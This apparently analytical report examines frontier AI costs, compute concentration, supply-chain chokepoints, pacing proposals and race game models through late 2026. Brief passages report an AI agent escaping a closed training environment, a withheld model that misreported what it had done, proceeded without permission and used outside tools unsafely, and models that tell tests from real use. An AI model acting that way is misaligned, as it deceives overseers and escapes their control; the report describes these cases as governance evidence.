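- Anthropic had $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had raised, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports. It then raised another $81.3 billion by listing its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).
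- SpaceX raised $75 billion in June.
- OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute.

The table shows how many companies could pay each bill with money on that scale. The last column instead starts from total investment in AI, which Epoch AI expected to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. The five large American developers used 38% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and devoted somewhat more than half of that to research and training, or about a fifth of the world total. If frontier research receives the same share of investment, it has about $200 billion a year.

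| What the developer pays for | Bill in 2030 | Companies able to pay at 2026 levels | Developers that $200 billion a year supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, cost doubling each year | $8 billion | 8, including Apple | 25 |
| One run, cost growing 2.4 times a year | $16.6 billion | 7 | 12 |
| Run and research at MiniMax's ratio, cost doubling | $35 billion | 7 | 5 |
| Run and research at MiniMax's ratio, 2.4 times | $73 billion | 5 | 2 |
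| Run and research at OpenAI's ratio, cost doubling | $83 billion | 5 | 2 |
| Run and research at OpenAI's ratio, 2.4 times | $173 billion | 3 at most, using most of their capital spending | 1 |

Including research costs reduces the number of developers far more than assuming a faster growth rate does. The starting figure matters just as much, since using Matsuoka's $1.5 billion instead of $500 million triples every projected cost and raises the largest above $500 billion a year.

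States are priced out of frontier training sooner than the largest companies. The roughly $35 billion that Europe plans to spend on its gigafactories would pay for two runs at $16.6 billion each, but only one year of the cheapest programme that includes research. Rich governments could raise much more if they treated frontier AI as a military necessity, but no public commitment so far is on that scale.

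Companies' budgets will also change by 2030. If total AI investment doubled to $2 trillion, two developers could afford the $173 billion programme and eleven could afford the $35 billion one. A financial bust, by contrast, could remove the specialist developers first. The table also leaves out the possibility that a follower gets close to the frontier without paying the full cost, as Moonshot has. Matsuoka expects the cost of reproducing the previous frontier to fall to about $5 million by 2030, at least 3,600 times less than the cost of a new frontier run.

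The middle rows of the table are the most realistic, because no developer reaches the frontier with one training run and no research, and few will need to explore as much as OpenAI did. These rows suggest that two to seven developers will be able to afford frontier training by 2030. The estimate is a range because a single number would imply too much precision.

### What Anthropic has already promised to spend

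Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had contractual commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 2 November. A later amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026.

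That leaves about $381 billion for the next three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year. If Anthropic devotes 60% of it to training and research, as it did in 2025, it will spend about $70 billion a year on them. This is close to the $73 billion programme in the table, so Anthropic has in effect already signed contracts for frontier development at roughly that cost.

Anthropic's $895.4 billion in disclosed commitments could come to anywhere from about $680 billion to $1.07 trillion. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions or on contracts that can end early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions another $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments outside the total.

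Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so it must keep growing to cover these payments. According to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic must reserve computing power years ahead, when future sales are still uncertain. He says the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its expectations. Some contracts require payment even for capacity that Anthropic doesn't use.

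Press accounts of Anthropic's losses give different impressions of whether it can afford this. AdValorem attributes the third-quarter operating loss of $567 million largely to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing, which also names $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

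The net losses are much larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half of the year and $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Mowshowitz explains that the first-half loss arose because Anthropic's rising value forced it to revalue notes that convert into shares. The business itself had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in that half. The third-quarter loss probably has a similar cause, since operations account for so little of it.

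The short-term contracts matter more to newcomers than the accounting losses. Anthropic says computing capacity bought this way costs significantly more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts. A newcomer that cannot commit to payments years ahead would have to buy most of its computing at the higher price.

### When the leaders run out of chips to take

Money may not be the tightest limit by 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI points out that this can't continue for long. In its illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow fourfold a year while the total triples:

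share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, they have almost nothing left to take from other users, so their computing power can grow only as fast as the total supply.

Fourfold annual growth in frontier computing would then require the whole industry to more than double its investment each year, even after allowing for better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, doubling alone would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, growth in frontier computing slows but does not stop, because even constant investment adds chips every year.

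The limit could arrive sooner than in the illustration. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power and have their own frontier labs. If they kept all of it for themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic together could have at most about two-thirds of the total, a share they would reach in just over four years. But Google already rents many chips to Anthropic, and it may prefer the rental income to keeping all its chips.

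Four years into the illustration, the two leaders hold 63% of the world's computing power, leaving 37% for all other developers, companies and governments combined, only slightly more than either leader has alone. Even a rival with plenty of money might then be unable to buy enough chips at a reasonable price, especially if the leaders had reserved future production under contracts like Anthropic's.

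Once the leaders can grow only as fast as supply, the cost of a frontier run should also rise more slowly. Others could then afford one more easily, but they would not necessarily get closer to the leaders. In the meek models equations, a rival that always spends a tenth as much as the leader is about ten and a half months behind. If the leader's computing power only triples each year and methods improve as before, the gap grows to about 13 months, because the leader takes longer to increase its effective compute tenfold. Slower growth among the leaders would add developers to the frontier only if those developers' budgets and chip supplies grew faster than the leaders'.

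## Arguments that a small field gives governments leverage

If only two to seven developers can afford frontier training in 2030, governments will be able to identify, inspect and license them more easily than they could a hundred, and will have a better chance of bringing them into an agreement. Such concentration worries competition authorities, but it may make safety rules easier to enforce.

A small field helps most with agreements between developers. Three developers form three pairs that have to trust each other, seven form 21, and twenty form 190. If each developer has a 95% chance of keeping a promise to slow down, whatever the others do, the chance that all of them keep it is 86% with three developers, 70% with seven and 36% with twenty.

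Events in mid-2026 gave the argument some support. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published similar proposals for regulating frontier AI within about five weeks of one another. In the same period, the US government twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models. Every leader on Epoch AI's index since 2023 had been one of those three companies, so their proposals represented most of the frontier.

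### Acting through computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments should regulate AI partly through the chips it runs on. A large training run is detectable because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are also excludable, because a government can keep a physical object from a buyer far more easily than it can stop people copying data, algorithms or trained models. Computing power is quantifiable, so developers can report it in standard units. Finally, a few companies dominate several steps in making AI chips, which gives governments a small number of places to act.

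Sastry and colleagues describe three ways governments could use this leverage. They could monitor developers more closely, for example by requiring cloud companies to report large training runs or by keeping an international register of AI chips. They could change who gets computing power, or pool it in a joint international project. They could enforce rules directly, by limiting how many chips a buyer can connect together or by requiring several parties to approve a risky run. Some of these ideas are in trials, and others still need basic research. The 19 authors disagreed about which were desirable, and five of them worked at OpenAI, one of the companies such rules would cover.

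Existing rules mostly identify frontier developers by the compute used in a single training run, but a disclosure from December 2026 suggests that this is becoming a poor method. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. These models, including some that advanced the frontier, fall below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per FLOP, a run at that threshold costs about $170 million, so some frontier runs may also be much cheaper than the $500 million that Bengio and colleagues gave.

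A run of 10^26 FLOP is also fairly hard to notice. About 29,000 H100s working at 40% of their top speed can finish it in 100 days. At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips, they would draw about 32 megawatts. The AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 could have handled roughly 550 such runs at once. A government could find the data centres but couldn't tell from outside which ones held a frontier model.

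*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs, while developers were turning to models that reason for longer when they answer. Caputo also saw signs that gains from pretraining were running out. OpenAI's recent results contradict this, but developers may be getting those gains from better methods as well as larger runs. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase attributes a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to using compute more efficiently.

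Regulators could instead measure a developer's total computing power. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 times what the example needs, and no company can hide that much hardware. Measuring the total would identify the leaders but could miss a follower with 30,000 chips and good methods. Sastry and colleagues recognise that better methods and small specialised models would limit what compute rules can do. They recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated and reviewing the controls periodically.

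### Chokepoints and export controls

Governments can also act further up the supply chain, where there are fewer companies than at the AI frontier. The table uses the same concentration index as before. The first row uses Epoch AI's estimates of computing power, and the others come from Akimitsu.

| Step | Who dominates it | Index | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of five American AI developers | OpenAI has 28% | 2,220 | 4.5 |
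| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply all of it | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the chip | TSMC has 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML is the only maker | 10,000 | 1 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China produces 99% | 9,804 | 1 |

Governments would keep this kind of leverage even if the number of frontier developers grew, because all of them would still need the chips. But no single government controls the whole supply chain. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese and two of the three memory makers are South Korean, so the United States depends on its allies to enforce controls.

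Akimitsu uses a simple rule to show why cutting off such an input does more damage than raising its price:

% rise in a product's cost ≈ input's share of that cost × % rise in the input's price

Doubling the price of an input that makes up 1% of a chip's cost raises the chip's cost by about 1%, but if nobody will sell the input, the manufacturer can't make the chip.

American export controls have clearly limited China's computing power, but their effect on the quality of Chinese models is much less clear. Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, yet Moonshot's best model is about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. The controls may still have made a large difference, since nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips. The controls have also given the US government a say over projects in other countries, such as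 the data centre in Abu Dhabi.

China also has a chokepoint in gallium and germanium. It began requiring licences to export them in 2023 and banned sales to American buyers a year later. Gallium then became much more expensive outside China. Akimitsu argues that policy can undo this dominance because it comes from processing capacity, not geology. Plants that already process bauxite and zinc ores could supply about five times current gallium production if they added equipment to recover it. The same reasoning applies to chip controls, which give China a strong incentive to build its own supply chain, but replacing ASML's machines is much harder than adding equipment to a refinery.

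### Time to prepare

A government that can't stop a dangerous capability from spreading may still be able to prepare for it. Dangerous capabilities should appear first at the developers with the largest computing budgets and spread as costs fall. Heim and Pilz call the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread a critical period, in which leading developers can warn governments and help build defences. Strict oversight of a few large developers can therefore deal with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

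The length of this period depends on when the developer notices the danger as well as on how quickly others catch up:

time to prepare ≈ months the leader had the model before release + followers' lag − months before the leader reports the danger

If a developer uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, reports the danger one month after training ends, and open-weight models match it six months after release, society has seven months to respond before open-weight models catch up. The six-month lag is realistic for cyber security, where measured lags run from four to seven months. Seven months is long enough to fix many security flaws but short for making law. The British competition regulator took 15 months just to decide whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was a merger.

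Preparation periods also overlap, so governments would have to prepare for the newest capability while an older one was still spreading. Since early 2024, the best public model has typically held its lead for about seven weeks, which means that two or three stronger models appear during a four-month lag. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, or thieves steal them, the preparation period ends immediately.

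Whether lead time helps defenders depends on the capability. In cyber security, a leading model can find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Greg Brockman calls this limited period a "defenders window". OpenAI accepts that open models will increasingly approach today's frontier. Biology may favour attackers even when defenders have the better model. Heim and Pilz add that small specialised models trained with little compute could help someone design a biological weapon, in which case the warning might not come from a large developer.

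If export controls or secrecy lengthened the lag behind the leading companies, governments would have more time, but those companies would also be the only ones with the best AI for longer.

### The proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on when to hold back. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, and setting the first limit according to whether people can still monitor what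 models do.

Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. It does explain why OpenAI wants other developers to accept limits too. In September OpenAI halted training and testing of its strongest models because an AI agent had escaped a closed training environment, and it says the halt set it back against competitors.

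Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, offering to work on shared measures but listing three drawbacks of relying on loss. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives the details in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). First, loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a cap could stop a weaker model before a stronger one. GPT-4.5, for example, had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability measure, against o3's 149. Second, a developer could change its training to worsen the loss without making the model less capable. Third, a cap would encourage more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways people didn't intend. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries that developers could use the time under a cap to find better ways to train, and that progress might then jump when the cap loosened. Kaplan suggests also tracking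 the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version of the proposal, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They would welcome it but prefer other ways of slowing down. They note that a very capable model could be worse at predicting ordinary text if it never used the letter Z.

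The proposals would also need cooperation from developers outside the leading group. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight models with a fixed perplexity have gained capability 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold for closed models under a cap. If it did, the leaders would continue at about half speed, and a follower that ignored the cap and kept its old speed would close the gap at the other half:

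months until the follower draws level ≈ current lag ÷ (1 − 0.52)

A follower four months behind would catch up in about eight months, and one six months behind in about a year. Across Ivanov's interval, catching up would take between six months and two years. It could take longer in practice, because a follower has less to copy when the leaders slow down. An agreement among the American leaders alone would therefore gain useful time, but Chinese developers would need to join fairly soon.

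If followers did join, a common cap would at first restrict them little, since they would probably still be below it. But the cost of reaching a fixed limit keeps falling, by almost fourfold a year in the meek models equations, so a limit that costs $500 million to reach at first would cost about $33 million two years later. More developers would then reach the limit and have to be willing to stop there, so a successful cap would gradually enlarge the field whose small size had made negotiation possible.

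Kaplan's additional measures require more of outsiders. Independent testers don't need the developer's help to check an open-weight model's capability or its ability to evade monitoring. But only Moonshot and Z.ai can report how much AI speeds up their own research. They also can't stop others from training a model past the limit once they publish its weights.

Many people inside the leading companies agree that the companies lack the means to coordinate. More than 1,200 employees signed a statement asking the US government to help build those means (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those who signed. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a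 pause, and warned that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic had gone further in June, when it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

### Leverage that expires

The number of developers a government would have to deal with can grow quickly. ChinaTechNews counts three Chinese models from June and July 2026 that came close to the American frontier, one each from Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba. All three developers are outside American jurisdiction, and two have published the weights of leading models. Withholding a licence, as Washington could do to OpenAI, would have little effect on them.

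This is a serious objection to any rule meant to keep a capability scarce permanently. It matters less for rules about the newest models, because the leaders stay ahead as long as their budgets and methods keep improving. A government could require safety tests of each new frontier model, although the requirement would cover a given capability for only a few months. But if the danger lies in a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, oversight of the leaders eventually stops protecting anyone from that danger.

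### Companies that can resist or shape the rules

Companies in a small field can also organise more easily against the regulator. Suppose a rule costs an industry $1 billion a year. Four companies sharing that cost equally would each lose $250 million and have good reason to lobby, whereas a thousand would each lose $1 million, and most would leave the lobbying to others.

OpenAI's executives have been heavily involved in politics. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, called the company's April 2026 policy proposals a real improvement and liked the ideas on auditing and incident reporting. But Calvin also pointed to Leading the Future, a political fund that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been its biggest donor. A regulator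 should judge OpenAI's proposals by the rules its leaders help to pass or block, though this doesn't show that the proposals are insincere.

Large developers may also welcome rules that hurt their smaller rivals more than them. A licence costing $100 million a year would equal about 0.25% of what Anthropic was spending on computing in late 2026, and about 70% of MiniMax's research computing budget. Exempting small developers, as Sastry and colleagues recommend for small-scale computing, would reduce this problem, but developers that follow the leaders using less computing could then escape the rules.

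### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can put great pressure on a single developer, though not always in the direction AI safety advocates want. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) traces Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon to the company's request for assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

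The courts have so far split on whether it could do so. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California ruled in August against a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

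The government could use that argument against any closed developer, since each controls its own model and might change it. Under the California ruling, however, officials can't use such powers to punish a company for what it says. The government's commercial leverage was also limited. Anthropic lost the goodwill of one very large customer, but its revenue still rose 45% in the third quarter, while the dispute was under way.

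The case weakens the assumption that governments will use leverage over developers to promote safety, because the company wanted limits on use and the government opposed them. A small field helps an irresponsible government obtain AI for surveillance as much as it helps a responsible one supervise AI. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through compute, and call for legal and procedural safeguards on all such controls.

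### Control by a few and the loss of outside checks

Some people who would belong to a small field have warned against having one. In August 2026 Altman said he worried that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI and leave everyone else without a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). OpenAI's November proposal also says that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. A policy that kept the field small to make it governable would give up some of that protection.

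Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, explains how market power can turn into a form of private government. Through its terms of service, a company can decide what research people may do with a model or whose access to suspend. Marciniak sees the greatest danger when people need a service, can't easily replace its provider, can't see how it makes decisions and have nowhere to appeal. Anthropic came close to creating this situation for the security firms it left out when it chose which companies could use Mythos. A company's size alone does not create the problem, and an independent right of appeal could reduce it even if the number of frontier developers stayed the same.

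Concentration also makes it harder for outsiders to check what developers claim. Marciniak argues that universities without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge results about frontier models. Free computing time from cloud companies helps, but it can steer researchers towards topics that suit the provider and leave them dependent on the companies they are supposed to evaluate. The article is a review and does not measure how common these problems are.

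Even an expert evaluator with a company's cooperation has to take some evidence on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of a February 2026 Anthropic risk report. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. But METR notes that the report relies substantially on evidence the public can't see, including Anthropic's research tests and its monitoring for signs that AI is speeding up its work.

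Most such checks happen because the developer allows them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but say that most risk management remained voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions were making parts of it a legal requirement. Testing has also become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use. With only a few frontier developers, a government could afford to place its own inspectors inside each one, with a legal right to see the evidence that METR could not publish. The public would then have to trust the inspectors' account as well as the company's, unless the law also let independent researchers examine the models.

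## Game models and recent conduct: does a smaller field race less?

A government can inspect three developers more easily than thirty, but three developers may still cut safety work to beat one another. Researchers study this risk by using game models to predict what each competitor will do when its success depends on what the others do. In most of these models, a smaller field is safer. But the risk also depends heavily on how close the leaders are to one another, how much they know about each other's work and how badly they want to avoid losing.

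### The original race model

The standard model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which became a journal article in 2016. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

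score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins, and only its precautions affect the risk of disaster. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Here e measures hostility between teams. When e = 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

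Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same safety level, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs x/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

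s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With three fully hostile teams (e = 1) and µ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of two-thirds, so the risk of disaster is 33%. If one team cut its safety by a further 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by half a percentage point, adding 0.0033 to its expected payoff. The extra risk would subtract 0.01 × 1/3, which is also 0.0033, so no team has a reason to change its safety level. With seven teams, the safety level falls to two-sevenths and the risk rises to 71%. Each team now wins only one time in seven, so a given shortcut is less likely to harm it but improves its chance of winning as much as before.

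### When more teams raise the risk

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two, three and seven teams, again with µ = 2. The same number of developers, two to seven, will probably be able to afford frontier training in 2030.

| What each team knows | Hostility | 2 teams | 3 teams | 7 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% | 71% |
| Only its own | 1 | 33% | 50% | 75% |
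| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 53% | 75% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Only its own | 0.5 | 19% | 25% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 0.5 | 23% | 32% | 55% |

In all these cases, adding teams usually raises the risk and never lowers it, and reducing hostility between teams never raises it. The risk is lowest when teams don't know their own capabilities or their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks.

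Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than safety shortcuts. With the importance of capability (µ) set to 4 and hostility between teams at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 3.1% for three. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. But each extra rival also gives every team a reason to cut safety, and with seven teams the risk rises to 12.5%.

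### Why the gap between the leaders matters

When every team knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety depends on its lead in capability over the second team and on hostility:

leader's safety = lead ÷ hostility, up to a maximum of 1

The second team can overtake the leader only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by at least the size of the lead. If the teams are fully hostile and the lead is 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.3, because a rival would have to give up all its precautions to catch up. The risk of disaster is then 70%. With a lead of 0.9, the risk is 10%.

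The number of teams matters here only because the best two in a large random group tend to be close together. But high costs don't remove teams at random. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic's best public model was only just ahead of OpenAI's, and Meta's was well behind both. If Meta had dropped out, the gap between the top two would have stayed the same, and in this version of the game model the risk would have too. Rising costs could therefore halve the number of teams without making the race between the top two any less dangerous.

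However, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which each player can wait until it understands the technology better. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is closer to the leader may risk using it, and would be more careful if it caught up.

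A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a disaster does the laggard 1 unit of harm, losing does it e units, and waiting guarantees that it loses. If it rushes, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing. Rushing then does it 0.1 + 0.5e units of harm on average, which is less than e whenever e is above 0.2. If rushing gives it only a 5% chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, e has to be above about 0.67 for rushing to be the better choice. In a three-player version, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a single leader or a three-way tie, provided hostility and the laggard's capability are both moderate.

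Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change the assumption that the best score always wins. They add a measure of decisiveness, m, to a race between two states:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not hostility, and the lead is the difference in scores. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99% chance when m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small shortcut is more likely to change the result. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except when decisiveness is high. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically.

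The earlier warning about information therefore applies mainly to races that the best team is almost sure to win. Frontier AI has not been such a race so far, because the lead has changed often. But a developer might expect a future lead to be decisive, for instance if its AI could speed up its research so much that rivals could not catch up.

### Models of racing between companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In UChicago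 News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but in a small field it can also make AGI safer. So a few rich developers might be safer than many rich ones. The benefit would shrink if rising training costs used up money that could have paid for safety.

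*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race, from the arrival of AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Field | Share of compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
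| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% risk and the 18 months come from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition so that three developers would spend half their compute on research. The figures are therefore illustrations, not forecasts, and are more useful for comparison. Losing one of three developers lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a rule that binds all three lowers it by 69. Restraint by a single developer also achieves much less than the rule.

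The table assumes that total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, developers may slow down as the field grows, but overall risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, for fields of up to five developers.

Gan also finds that developers would slow to the common rule's pace if all of them published their findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Today's open-weight releases are a poor substitute because they come late and leave much of the research private.

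In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), even two profit-seeking firms race when the danger is low, but they can restrain themselves when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder if firms can hide their newest capabilities, because a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, players race however large the shared catastrophe would be.

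*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper, examines firms that can stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when a rival stops, they all stop by the time the danger reaches a certain level, and this also holds for more than two firms. If they find out too slowly, even two firms may race until disaster strikes. A larger field with good monitoring could therefore be safer than two secretive companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to the secretive pair because they have unreleased models.

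### How costs add to the pressure

Most of these models fix the number of competitors and omit the cost of competing. High costs may keep developers out, but they also make delay expensive for those that remain. Anthropic's contracts, for example, come to about $1.4 billion a week in the year after September 2026, and postponing a new AI model would not cancel those payments.

Fast followers add to the pressure even if they never reach the frontier first. If a rival's release date is fixed, four more weeks of safety testing would use up more than half of the typical seven-week lead, but only about 15% of a six-month lead. When rivals can catch up cheaply, leaders therefore have a reason to release early, although the reward for being first is also smaller, which would reduce the incentive to race.

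### OpenAI's decision to hold back a model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal had first reported the decision that day. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

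Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. It also sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up that improvement.

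The decision shows that a developer in a close race can still hold back. But OpenAI already had a competitive model on the market. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it went without a stronger model for only a month or two. A developer without a competitive model might have decided differently.

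### Evidence of pressure from rivals

Executives have described the pressure themselves. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and he answered, "I think so," according to *Racing to Ruin*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. By September, Amodei and Sam Altman had joined calls for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

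These statements fit the models well, but they also suit companies that want to explain why they keep going. OpenAI made a more specific claim, that its September halt in training set it back against competitors. None of these statements shows that a developer shortened a particular safety test because of a rival. Showing that would require the test's original schedule and evidence of why it changed.

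### The United States and China

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines a country as racing if it acts mainly to speed up its own AI and reach AGI first. Such a country avoids rules that slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors.

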